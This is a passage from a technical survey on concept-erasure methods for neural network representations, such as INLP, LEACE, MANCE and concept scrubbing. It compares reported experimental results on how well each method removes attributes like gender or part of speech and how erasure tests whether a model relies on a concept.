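How much this matters depends on the purpose of the edit. An edit meant to protect an attribute should be judged by whether someone could train a new classifier to recover it, so a frozen probe's confusion does not show that the edit failed. Canby and colleagues accept this, and say that for protection, a probe should ideally output each label's share of the data rather than an even split. In their test set, 69.8 per cent of subjects are singular. A refitted probe that had learned only this share would score just 0.60 on their formula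 for removal.

When erasure is used to test what the model relies on, the later layers are frozen too. If a frozen probe confidently classifies an edited representation as "plural", a later layer might do the same, and the model would then behave as if the number had been changed at random. The low scores are therefore a reason for caution about using INLP and R-LACE in such tests. They do not necessarily apply to LEACE, which the experiment did not include and which leaves the frozen probe undecided in the two-cloud example. INLP and R-LACE also had higher completeness and lower erasure selectivity when the validation probes were linear instead of MLPs.

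Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same scores and the same kind of sentences to LLaMA-3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. On LLaMA, AlterRep had a completeness of 0.95, an erasure selectivity of 0.65 and a reliability of 0.77. Its reliability was higher than that of FGSM (0.42) and PGD (0.47), as it had been in BERT's final layer. On Pythia, AlterRep's erasure selectivity fell to 0.32 and its reliability to 0.49, below the 0.61 of both FGSM and PGD, so a ranking from one model may not hold in another.

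Khorasani and colleagues' own method did best on these sentences, with reliabilities of 0.87 on LLaMA and 0.89 on Pythia. It moves the final representation in the direction that raises the model's score for one verb form and lowers its score for the other, without using a probe to find the edit. They tested only methods that switch a concept, so it is still unknown whether methods that remove one score as badly in larger language models as in BERT.

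### INLP against the one-step methods

Comparisons of removal methods mostly use refitted probes. Haghighatkhah and colleagues argued that mean projection is more effective and less intrusive than INLP, which took 14 rounds in their test on GloVe vectors. The geometry supports their claim, since INLP's extra rounds remove directions that mean projection's single step preserves.

Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE, INLP and R-LACE on BERT's representations of the biographies. They plotted how well a new logistic classifier could predict gender against the mean squared change to the representations. Only LEACE reduced the classifier to chance with a small change, though R-LACE came close and INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster because it needs no gradient-based training.

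After LEACE, a retrained classifier predicted people's professions with 77.3 per cent accuracy, down from 79.3. The true-positive-rate gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

LEACE's loss of 2.0 points looks much better than INLP's losses of 5.7 points in the original experiment and 7.2 in the later rerun, though the three runs used differently prepared data. Part of LEACE's loss may be unavoidable, because gender helps to predict profession. Since the classifier was retrained, the result is evidence for deleting the one direction that LEACE removes, whichever method does it, so mean projection should lose about as much.

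Razdan and Balamurugan ran the clearest test of whether the effect of erasure depends on which directions are removed or only on how many. They used three language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The erased concept was whether the model had been told to show a trait, such as sycophancy or humour, or its opposite. For each of seven traits, they fitted the erasure on 120 examples, trained a new linear probe on another 40 and tested it on 40 more, rotating which examples filled each role. For comparison, they also removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. The table shows averages over all 21 combinations of model and trait, tested on new questions. Accuracy weights both classes equally, so chance is 50 per cent.

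| Edit | Dimensions removed | Accuracy of refitted probe | Squared change, as a share of the data's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.3% | 0 |
| LEACE | 1 | 66.3% | 0.079 |
| INLP | 1 | 82.9% | 0.079 |
| INLP | 8 | 72.4% | 0.250 |
| INLP | 20 | 66.9% | 0.551 |
| Random | 1 | 89.3% | 0.021 |
| Random | 20 | 89.1% | 0.439 |

INLP needed 20 dimensions and an edit seven times as large to match the result LEACE achieved with one dimension. The first steps of the two methods are almost identical in size, but the first LEACE step lowered the probe's accuracy by 23 points and the first INLP step lowered it by 6. The difference must come from the direction of the edit and where it moves the points.

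The results with random subspaces rule out the explanation that any deletion disrupts the probe. Razdan and Balamurugan matched these subspaces by number of dimensions, not by size of edit. Small edits don't explain the result, though, because removing 20 random dimensions changed the data more than five times as much as LEACE did and hardly affected the probe. They also tested a soft filter that shrinks some directions without deleting any. It left the probe's accuracy at 89.3 per cent, as expected for a map that a new classifier can invert.

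LEACE still left the probe 16 points above chance, probably because the sample was small. The models' representations have between 1,536 and 4,096 dimensions, so 120 examples give only a rough estimate of the class means. LEACE makes the means equal on those examples, but a difference remains on new ones. Razdan and Balamurugan's results show that LEACE makes a smaller edit than INLP for the same erasure. This is only indirect evidence of better erasure selectivity, because they did not measure accuracy on any other concept.

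### Points that land near the opposite class

A probe tested on the examples used to compute the erasure can do worse than chance. Richard Johansson proved this in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* for mean projection and a classifier that assigns each point to the class with the nearer mean.

After mean projection, both classes have the same mean. Suppose that this mean is zero, that each class has ten points, and that one point of the first class is at 3. If we leave that point out and recompute the means, the other nine points of its class add up to −3, so their mean is −1/3, while the mean of the second class is still 0. The point at 3 is closer to the second class's mean, so the classifier misclassifies it. The same happens to every point that does not lie exactly on the shared mean. In Johansson's experiments with mean projection,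 accuracy in this leave-one-out test was always exactly zero.

INLP had a similar effect on product reviews labelled as positive or negative. When word counts were the representation, cross-validated accuracy on the erased label fell almost to zero within a few rounds. With BERT representations, the fall took more rounds, especially on larger datasets. A review's nearest neighbour also tended to have the opposite label, most strongly when the representation had many more dimensions than there were examples.

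An accuracy far below 50 per cent reveals the label as surely as one far above it. Johansson used an algorithm that groups *dissimilar* points together, and it often recovered the original labels perfectly. It could do so even on random data whose labels were unrelated to the representations, because the edit itself had encoded the labels in the arrangement of the points. Meanwhile, a standard measure of the difference between the two groups' distributions kept falling, so anyone relying on it would have thought the erasure was going well.

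The problem disappears if one fits the projection on one part of the data and applies it to the rest. It affects anyone who wants to erase an attribute from a whole dataset and then publish the result. It also affects measurement, because a cross-validated score on the fitting data is weak evidence of how the edit will perform on new inputs.

### What nonlinear probes recover

Linear guardedness does not prevent nonlinear classifiers from finding the concept, and several recent studies measure how much they find. Avitan and colleagues trained a new MLP after each edit in 119 settings. Of these, 39 used text, covering 13 language models and three concepts: sycophancy, gender, and whether a response is safe. The other 80 used photographs of faces, with 40 attributes and two sets of control attributes for each.

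In the text settings, with a loss of at most one point on the control concept, the MLP still beat always guessing the most common class by an average of 18.3 points after LEACE and 14.1 points after INLP. Each average covers 38 of the 39 settings. On the photographs, the MLP's lead after linear erasure was 4 to 7 points. Results varied widely by concept. Linear erasure was enough for sycophancy, and the nonlinear methods brought no further improvement. Gender was the hardest concept to remove without harming the control concept, profession.

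INLP does better than LEACE here, whereas LEACE does better in the comparisons with linear probes. INLP removes more directions, some of which may carry nonlinear traces of the concept. The procedure also gives INLP an advantage, because Avitan and colleagues report its round with the least leakage, apparently chosen on the test data, while LEACE produces only one result.

Their own method, MANCE, trains an MLP to predict the concept and moves each representation in a direction that makes the prediction harder. It restricts each move to the directions in which nearby unedited representations vary. This is meant to keep the edited representation similar to one the model could have produced. The fullest version starts with LEACE and a step that reduces differences between the classes' covariances. With this version, the new MLP was 1.6 points above the baseline under the one-point limit and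 0.0 points above it under the three-point limit.

Those averages cover 33 and 37 of the 39 settings. A version that starts with LEACE alone left 1.4 points under the strictest limit and met that limit in 38 settings, so the simpler version did better there. A variant with the same starting steps but no restriction to natural directions left 5.7 points and met the strictest limit in only 20 settings. This supports the idea behind the method, at least for the control concepts the researchers chose.

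Saillenfest and Lemberger's LEOPARD learns an orthogonal projection that makes the classes' entire distributions match, not only their means. Its stronger form first applies an orthogonal version of LEACE. On the BERT biographies, keeping 150 of the 768 dimensions lowered an MLP's accuracy on gender from 99.4 to 55.9 per cent, close to the 53.5 per cent from always guessing the more common gender. Stopping nonlinear probes by projection thus meant deleting 618 dimensions, and accuracy on professions fell by 14.5 points, from 80.0 to 65.5 per cent. LEACE, by comparison, deletes one dimension and lowers accuracy on professions by about two points.

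Much of that loss seems to come from the method. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) also used BERT's representations of biographies, and kept accuracy at about 74 per cent for profession with accuracy for gender at about 56 per cent. They train one network to compress each representation into a code, and a second to rebuild the representation from the code and the concept's value. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the code and the concept. Since the second network receives the gender separately, the code can leave it out but must keep everything else.

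Simai and colleagues prove that the code hides the concept from every classifier and keeps all other information, provided that the reconstruction is perfect and the code is fully independent of the concept. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the representation. This is false for the biographies, where gender and profession are related, and training on a finite sample does not reach the ideal conditions. The practical evidence for the method is therefore its test results, as with MANCE and LEOPARD. The code is also a new representation, which the original network's next layer cannot use directly. To return to BERT's space, they have to supply a gender, so the method then sets the gender instead of erasing it.

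When a nonlinear probe fails to recover a concept, the concept may have been erased, or the probe may be too weak to find it. Avitan and colleagues trained their probe on 7,200 examples, while Saillenfest and Lemberger had about 260,000 biographies for training. A concept that looks erased in the smaller experiment might be recoverable with more data, so leakage figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

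The table summarises the methods for a concept with two values. The side effects were measured with different models, probes and datasets, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Guarantee | Dimensions removed | Measured side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | None after a fixed number of rounds | One per round; 8 to 300 in the main experiments | Erasure selectivity of 0.78 at 8 dimensions (Canby and colleagues); 5.7 points lost on professions after 300 rounds |
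| R-LACE | Linear guardedness if training finds the optimum | Chosen by the user; 1 is enough | Erasure selectivity of 0.78 at 33 dimensions (Canby and colleagues) |
| Mean projection, and SAL at full rank | Linear guardedness on the fitting data | 1 | Same retrained predictions as LEACE without a weight penalty, but usually a larger edit |
| LEACE | Linear guardedness on the fitting data, with the smallest mean squared change | 1 | 2.0 points lost on professions (Belrose and colleagues); change of 0.079 of the data's spread (Razdan and Balamurugan) |
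| SPLINCE | Linear guardedness on the fitting data, with the covariance with one task unchanged | 1 | An edit at least as large as LEACE's, and much larger if task and concept nearly coincide |
| AlterRep | None; switches the concept's value | None deleted outright | Erasure selectivity of 0.72 on BERT (Canby and colleagues) and 0.65 on LLaMA-3-8B (Khorasani and colleagues) |
| LEOPARD after LEACE | Linear guardedness on the fitting data; none against nonlinear probes | 618 of 768 in the example above | 14.5 points lost on professions (Saillenfest and Lemberger) |
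| MANCE, fullest version | None | Up to 3 in the starting steps; then moves each point separately | At most 1 point lost on the control concept in 33 of 39 text settings (Avitan and colleagues) |
| Code with separate concept input | Hides the concept from all classifiers, under ideal conditions | Not a projection | About 74% accuracy left on professions (Simai and colleagues) |

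## Using erasure to test whether a model relies on a concept

Probes measure how an edit changes a model's representations, not its behaviour. Razdan and Balamurugan, for instance, trained a new probe after every edit but generated no text from the edited models, so their results don't show whether the models behaved differently. Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which measures behaviour directly. They erase a property from the representations inside a running network, let the remaining layers continue from the edited version, and record how much worse the predictions get.

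### Erasing grammar from BERT

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase one of six properties from BERT's final-layer representations. They stopped when a linear classifier's accuracy came within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. They then fed the edited representations to BERT's frozen word-prediction layer.

Deleting almost anything can do some harm, so a drop in accuracy is not enough to show that BERT uses the property. Elazar and colleagues added two controls:

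- **Random directions.** They delete the same number of directions, chosen at random. If this does as much damage as INLP, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property.
- **True labels.** INLP may also have deleted information that only correlates with the property. They attach 32 numbers that encode the true label to each edited representation, and retrain the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label is enough to explain the damage. If it does not, the edit removed something else as well, so its erasure selectivity was poor.

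The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy as a percentage. The input included the words BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any edit was about 94 per cent.

| Erased property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | After INLP | After random removal | After INLP, with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
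| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The 12-tag version of part of speech is the clearest case. INLP lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with four for random removal, and supplying the true tags restored accuracy. The result for dependency relations, the grammatical links between words, is much weaker. INLP removed 738 of 768 dimensions, random removal did nearly as much damage, and the true labels restored only part of the accuracy.

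BERT's mistakes also suggest that the edit removed part-of-speech information and did not just damage the representations in general. In a version of the test that hid the words from BERT, erasing the 12 tags lowered accuracy by 66 points on determiners such as "the" and 74 points on conjunctions, but by only 9 on nouns. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". It predicted a noun or verb for 200 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks before the edit, and for 3,982 after it.

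Erasing phrase boundaries did not hurt the model's performance, although a probe could find them with 83 to 85 per cent accuracy. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was about 0.09 in magnitude. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high probe score does not imply that the model uses the property. The phrase-boundary result supports this better than the correlation. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, and the effects are not on the same scale because INLP removed between 22 and 738 directions, depending on the property.

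The true-label control is easy to pass, because the retrained layer can compensate for damage and the label may add information that the model never had. Knowing a hidden word's part of speech, for example, helps BERT predict the word. After the 12 tags were erased and the correct tag was supplied for each word, accuracy on hidden words was 66.5 per cent, compared with 57.0 per cent before any edit. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the edit may have removed unrelated properties even when accuracy recovers.

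Hewitt and Liang's control task does not work as a control here, because running INLP on its random labels deletes word identity, which BERT needs to predict words. Elazar and colleagues still tested it and found that accuracy fell faster than with random directions but more slowly than with the real properties. They argue that this result is weak evidence about whether the real erasures were valid.

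### When erasing the answer changes nothing

A random control is useful only if removing that many directions could plausibly affect the model's predictions. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tested amnesic probing on a task where the features that determine the answer are known. The model must decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single noun phrase. "She has a poodle" implies "She has a dog", but "She has no poodle" does not imply "She has no dog". The answer depends on how the two noun phrases are related and on whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of inference.

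They ran INLP on the final-layer representation that feeds the model's classifier. In one version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, erasing the relation between the noun phrases lowered probe accuracy from 80.6 to 40.2 per cent, and erasing the type of context lowered it from 87.7 to 41.4. Neither edit changed the model's task accuracy, originally 79.8 per cent, by more than 0.1 points. Erasing both features together raised it by 0.3 points.

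Rozanova and colleagues then erased the correct answer itself. Accuracy fell by only 1.6 points in this model, but by 16.5 points in another version of RoBERTa. It did not change in two BERT models, but those results are uninformative because the probe could hardly predict the answer even before erasure, and INLP did not lower its score.

They attribute this to INLP removing too little from a large and redundant representation. The features have only two or three values, so each round deletes few directions. Deleting a few random directions had no effect either, so the control could not distinguish a feature the model does not use from one it stores in several places. Barez and colleagues likewise note that transformers can represent the same information across many components and subspaces. The same objection applies to the phrase boundaries in BERT, where INLP removed only 22 or 36 directions.

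Redundancy does not fully explain why the model was still right 78 per cent of the time after INLP erased the answer. Rozanova and colleagues describe the model's last layer as linear. If that layer acted directly on the edited representation, it would be a linear classifier for the answer with 78 per cent accuracy, but INLP's own classifier was down to 41 per cent. Either the model processes the edited representation nonlinearly before it answers, or INLP's classifiers missed a direction that the model can use.

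Rozanova and colleagues also propose the reverse test, which they call mnestic probing. It keeps only the directions that INLP found and deletes everything else, so it tests whether those directions are sufficient for the task, not whether they are necessary. The model's accuracy rose quickly as they added back the directions for the correct answer or for the two features combined, and nearly as quickly for the relation between the noun phrases. For the type of context, accuracy rose not much faster than with random directions.

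The reverse test, which adds directions back, needs comparisons with many random sets of directions. Adding enough directions of any kind restores accuracy, and with as few as three random directions, accuracy ranged from far below the full model's to equal to it. Comparing against only one random set could therefore make a relevant feature look irrelevant.

### Amnesic probing with a smaller edit

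When INLP deletes most of the space, as it did for dependency relations, even removing the same number of random directions is destructive. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. Each cell in the table gives word-prediction accuracy in per cent after the erasure, then after removing as many random directions. Accuracy before any edit was 94.1 per cent.

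| Method | Dependency relation | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than the real erasure for two of the three properties, so the test gave no evidence that BERT uses those two. With mean projection and LEACE, the real erasure always did more damage than the random one. Supplying the true labels after either of these erasures raised accuracy to between 96.6 and 96.8 per cent for every property, but after INLP it raised accuracy to only 87.1 per cent for dependency relations and 92.2 per cent for the 45 tags.

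INLP's failure probably comes partly from how the researchers matched the random control. In the version with hidden words, they counted 900 directions for the 45 tags, although the space has only 768 dimensions. Many of INLP's directions must overlap, and removing them lowered the measured rank of the data by only 440. Removing 900 independent random directions, however, would almost certainly delete everything. Consistent with this, the average cosine similarity between the representations before and after removal was −0.03 for the random control and 0.47 for INLP. A fair control would match the number of dimensions lost, not the number of classifier weights.

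The erasure method also affects how much BERT seems to rely on a property. For the 12 tags, the estimated loss is 21 points with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Mean projection and LEACE delete the same directions, so the gap between them comes from where they move the representations, which affects the loss because the word-prediction layer is frozen. Some of the measured loss therefore comes from the edit itself rather than from removing the property. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run on one model, but these differences are large.

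Belrose and colleagues found that the choice of erasure method can also affect which layer seems to matter most. They erased 18 part-of-speech tags from one BERT layer at a time and ran the later layers on the result. After 20 rounds, INLP had reduced the rank of the representations by 360, yet a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE reduced the rank by 17. The damage was greatest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11, using INLP but subtracting the effect of removing random directions.

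### Concept scrubbing

Erasing a concept from one layer doesn't remove it from later ones. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. INLP leaves nonlinear traces of a concept, which the next layers can turn back into a linear form.

LEACE has the same limitation. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), LEACE removed a measure of an object's spatial extent after an early block of the network. After the next attention step, a linear probe could read the measure almost as well as without the edit. An erasure in one layer can therefore leave a model's behaviour unchanged even if the model relies on the concept.

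Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. An edit in an early layer changes the representations in all later ones, so erasers fitted to the unedited network might fail when used together. Concept scrubbing fits them in order:

1. Compute the representations at the first layer and fit LEACE to them.
2. Apply this eraser and pass the edited representations to the next layer.
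3. Fit a new eraser to what that layer receives, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

The table shows how scrubbing part of speech from language models affected their ability to predict text, measured in bits per byte (lower is better). The last row gives the score for predicting each token from its overall frequency alone, without context.

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
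|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Removing random subspaces had almost no effect, so the damage is specific to the directions that vary with part of speech. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on part of speech. They attribute SAL's larger effect to the damage it does to other information, and point out that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate this reliance.

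LEACE probably also overestimates how much a model relies on a concept, at least in some models. After scrubbing, the 160M, 6.9B and 12B versions of Pythia predicted text worse than token frequencies alone do. A model that had only lost information could still predict from those frequencies, so the later layers must have mishandled the edited representations.

### Refitting the probe

Many researchers use a test that takes less compute than amnesic probing. They train one probe, delete its direction and see whether the model still does its task. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) used refitted probes to check whether this deletion removes the information at all.

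The experiments use artificial tasks in which the correct answer at every position is known. In the parity task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the bracket task, it reports how many brackets are open. In a third task, there are six possible answers, and the correct one depends on the order of the symbols. Jiang trained five kinds of small network, each with four layers and 128 dimensions, four times on each task. The networks included transformers and Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention.

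In 58 of the 60 networks, deleting the probe's direction and training a new probe changed the accuracy by no more than 0.02. For a transformer on the bracket task, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion. For Mamba on parity, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after.

A two-coordinate example shows why the model's behaviour can't settle the question after such an edit. Let the concept y be either 1 or −1, and let the representation contain it twice, h = (y, y). Suppose the probe happens to use only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one reads y from the second coordinate without error. What happens to the model depends on which copy it uses:

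- If the next layer reads the first coordinate, the model fails, although y is still available. A large drop does not show that the model needs y to be present in the representation.
- If the next layer reads the second coordinate, the model works as before. The lack of a drop doesn't show that the model can do without y, because the edit never removed it.

Deleting one direction would be enough in this example if it were the direction between the class means. The means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so mean projection deletes the diagonal and sends every point to the origin. A probe with a penalty on its weights would also tend towards the diagonal, because the penalty is smaller when the weight is split between two coordinates than when it is all on one. Jiang's argument is therefore an objection to deleting whichever direction a probe uses, not to every edit that removes one dimension. Parity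 has only two values, so deleting one direction with mean projection or LEACE should prevent linear probes from detecting it, but Jiang's erasure experiments use INLP.

The same problem occurs in larger models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that removing ten-dimensional subspaces associated with the language of a text lowered a frozen probe's accuracy to between 24 and 36 per cent in three language models, but left it at 95 per cent in a fourth. A refitted linear probe could still identify the language after the edit. Directions fitted without language labels could also disrupt the frozen probe, so its failure was not specific to language.

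Redundant copies of a concept can also cause an intervention to miss a real effect. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes probes trained with dropout, which randomly zeroes coordinates and so discourages a probe from relying on one copy. Interventions based on these probes showed that question-answering models used syntax, which interventions based on ordinary probes had not detected.

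### Matched random subspaces

Jiang then replaced the single deletion with INLP and, as a control, erased a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Jiang measured relative loss, the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that is lost after erasure: (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance). For example, a model whose accuracy on parity falls from 100 to 64.5 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent, has a relative loss of 0.71.

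The table includes some of the small networks and two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which Jiang fine-tuned on the tasks. Chance accuracy for the probe is 0.50 on parity and 0.09 on brackets.

| Task and model | Directions removed | Refitted probe | Loss after INLP | Loss after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small transformer | 96 of 128 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
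| Parity, small Mamba-2 | 66 of 128 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Brackets, small transformer | 100 of 128 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 of 768 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 of 768 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Brackets, Pythia-160M | 256 of 768 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Brackets, Mamba-130M | 256 of 768 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Deleting one direction lowered the small networks' performance by between 0 and 4.9 per cent on parity and the six-answer task. An appendix gives average drops of 19 per cent for Mamba and 32 per cent for the transformer on parity, so the size of the single-direction effect is uncertain. INLP lowered performance by at least 0.78 in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while removing matched random subspaces lowered it by at most 0.039. Most of the networks' performance therefore depended on representations that had looked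 irrelevant.

The bracket results are harder to interpret because INLP reached its limit of 100 directions in every small network, and deleting 100 random directions out of 128 is itself destructive. With 32 directions removed, the transformer lost 0.83 after INLP and 0.04 after random removal, which is much clearer evidence that it relies on the erased concept. Two older recurrent designs still lost 0.14 and 0.28 after random removal of 32 directions.

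INLP often failed to finish the erasure. In nine of the 15 combinations of task and small network, all four runs reached the 100-direction limit. In the pretrained models, only four of 16 runs got down to chance before the limit of 256. Jiang therefore treats the losses in the pretrained models as lower bounds on the loss from complete erasure. This assumes that all of the damage comes from losing the target, which the control doesn't fully establish because it matches the number of dimensions but not how much the data vary along them. Jiang also tested single random directions with similar variance, and removing them did almost no harm. The results also vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

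Jiang erases the same property that the model has to output, so a large loss is expected, especially on parity, where the edits are mostly in the last few layers. The experiment is best understood as a check of whether INLP can detect reliance where reliance is nearly certain. Rozanova and colleagues ran the same kind of check when they erased the correct answer, and INLP mostly failed it. Jiang's success does not show that the test would work for a concept that is only one of many influences on the output.

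Even Jiang's data include an exception. In one small Mamba network, removing only 23 directions with INLP brought a refitted probe for parity down to 0.514, yet the network still solved the task well. The edit was in the last layer, where little computation remains to recompute the answer. The network most likely used a nonlinear trace of parity or a direction that the probe missed.

Another possible control is an eraser fitted to shuffled labels. Its direction comes from the same procedure and data as the real one but has no link to the concept. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, a probe for spatial extent still scored 0.902 after such an edit, so the fitting procedure alone did not make spatial extent unreadable. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) combines shuffled targets, random subspaces and a linear probe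 for what remains after the edit. However, its random subspaces do not always have as many dimensions as the eraser removes, which weakens that comparison.

None of these controls separates the target concept from concepts that correlate with it in the data, because an eraser fitted to the real labels also removes part of those concepts.

### Readable layers and fragile layers

The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the layer where an edit does the most harm. Jiang deleted a single probe direction at each layer of the pretrained models on the bracket task. In Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, the last layer, where it scored 99.0 per cent, but deleting its direction there reduced the model's relative accuracy by only 0.7 per cent. Deleting the probe direction at layer 19 reduced it by 46 per cent. In Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but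 the deletion did the most harm at layer 7. By Jiang's own argument, these figures measure how sensitive each layer is to a small edit, not where the model needs the information.

Technical choices can distort such comparisons. Some software returns Mamba's representation from before a block has added its output, so a researcher may probe one vector and edit another. The two differ by more than 90 per cent of their length at either end of the network. Rescaling the coordinates before training a probe can also produce a direction along which the original data hardly vary. In Mamba-130M on parity, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, so the 0.02 per cent loss from deleting it was not evidence about the model.

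Activation patching tests whether a representation is enough to produce an answer. The researcher copies a representation from the model's run on one input into its run on another, then checks whether the answer changes to match the first input. At layer 22 of Mamba-130M, copying the representation at a single position recovered 97.5 per cent of the difference in the model's score for the correct parity answer. That representation was almost sufficient for the answer, even though Jiang found no clear loss on parity at any layer after deleting one probe direction.

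## How overlap between concepts limits selective erasure

An eraser fitted to gender labels can also remove information about profession from a representation, for two reasons. The labels may be correlated in the data, for example if most of the nurses are women. Or the network may store the two concepts along directions that are not at right angles, so that deleting one also removes part of the other. Either problem can occur alone. A network could store gender and profession in separate coordinates even if the two are correlated in the biographies it processes. It could also store two unrelated concepts along nearly the same direction because it has too few dimensions for all its concepts.

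### How a probe comes to use the wrong concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied the first problem under conditions that ought to favour the probe. They call the concept to be erased the probing concept and the one worth keeping the main task. Their lemma has three assumptions:

1. The concept and the task occupy separate coordinates of a frozen representation.
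2. The concept's coordinates alone are enough for a linear probe to classify the concept perfectly.
3. Consider a "clean" probe that uses only those coordinates. Among the points closest to its boundary, the task's coordinates also separate the concept's two classes.

Under these assumptions, a probe that maximises its margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest point) always puts some weight on the task's coordinates. This widens the margin but does not improve accuracy, because the clean probe is already perfect.

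The proof tilts the clean probe's weight vector slightly towards the task, keeping its length fixed. With a tilt of 0.1 radians, the concept's contribution to each score shrinks by only 0.5 per cent, while the task's coordinates enter with a weight of about 10 per cent. A small enough tilt always increases the distance between the boundary and the nearest points. Points further away may end up closer to the boundary, but not close enough to reduce the margin, so some tilted probe has a wider margin than the clean one.

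Suppose the horizontal coordinate encodes gender (positive for women) and the vertical one profession (positive for nurses, negative for surgeons). Four groups of people sit at four points:

| Group | Share | Original position | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 40% | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.4, 0.4) |
| Male surgeons | 40% | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.4, −0.4) |
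| Female surgeons | 10% | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (1.6, −1.6) |
| Male nurses | 10% | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (−1.6, 1.6) |

The probe that uses only gender has weights (1, 0) and a margin of 1. The points nearest its boundary are the female nurses and the male surgeons, and profession separates these two groups as well as gender does. The probe with the widest margin has weights proportional to (1, 1) and a margin of 1.41, so it relies on profession as much as on gender.

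Support vector machines maximise the margin directly. Kumar and colleagues note that logistic classifiers approach the same solution on separable data if trained for long enough. They also prove that the third assumption is necessary when the concept has only one coordinate, because without it the probe with the widest margin is the clean one.

### What INLP then deletes

If INLP starts from such a probe, three things can go wrong, according to the main theorem of Kumar and colleagues:

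- **Mixing.** If the probe uses both sets of coordinates, projecting out its direction makes the task's coordinates depend on the concept, and later projections cannot undo this.
- **Deleting the wrong feature.** If the probe uses only the task's coordinates, the first round damages the task and leaves the concept as it was.
- **Collapse.** Each further round shortens the representations as long as its probe finds a new direction in which they still vary. Enough rounds can reduce everything to zero.

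The table shows this mixing. Before the edit, all nurses had a profession coordinate of 1, but after one round, male nurses have 2 and female nurses have 0. A frozen profession classifier that did not use gender would now classify the male nurses with confidence and place the female nurses on its decision boundary. A second round would remove the only remaining direction and move all four groups to the origin.

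Making the four groups equally large would help mean projection and LEACE. The difference between the average woman and the average man is (2.8, 1.2) with the original shares, but (4, 0) with equal ones. The latter is horizontal, so deleting that direction does not change the profession coordinate. Equal group sizes would not help an INLP probe that maximises its margin, because the points stay where they are. If the researcher can balance the data before fitting, the correlation is therefore easier to handle with methods based on averages.

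### Tests on classifiers that ignore the concept

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the failures also occur without their assumptions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on three datasets of real text and varied how often the concept and task labels agreed, from 50 per cent (no correlation) to 100 per cent.

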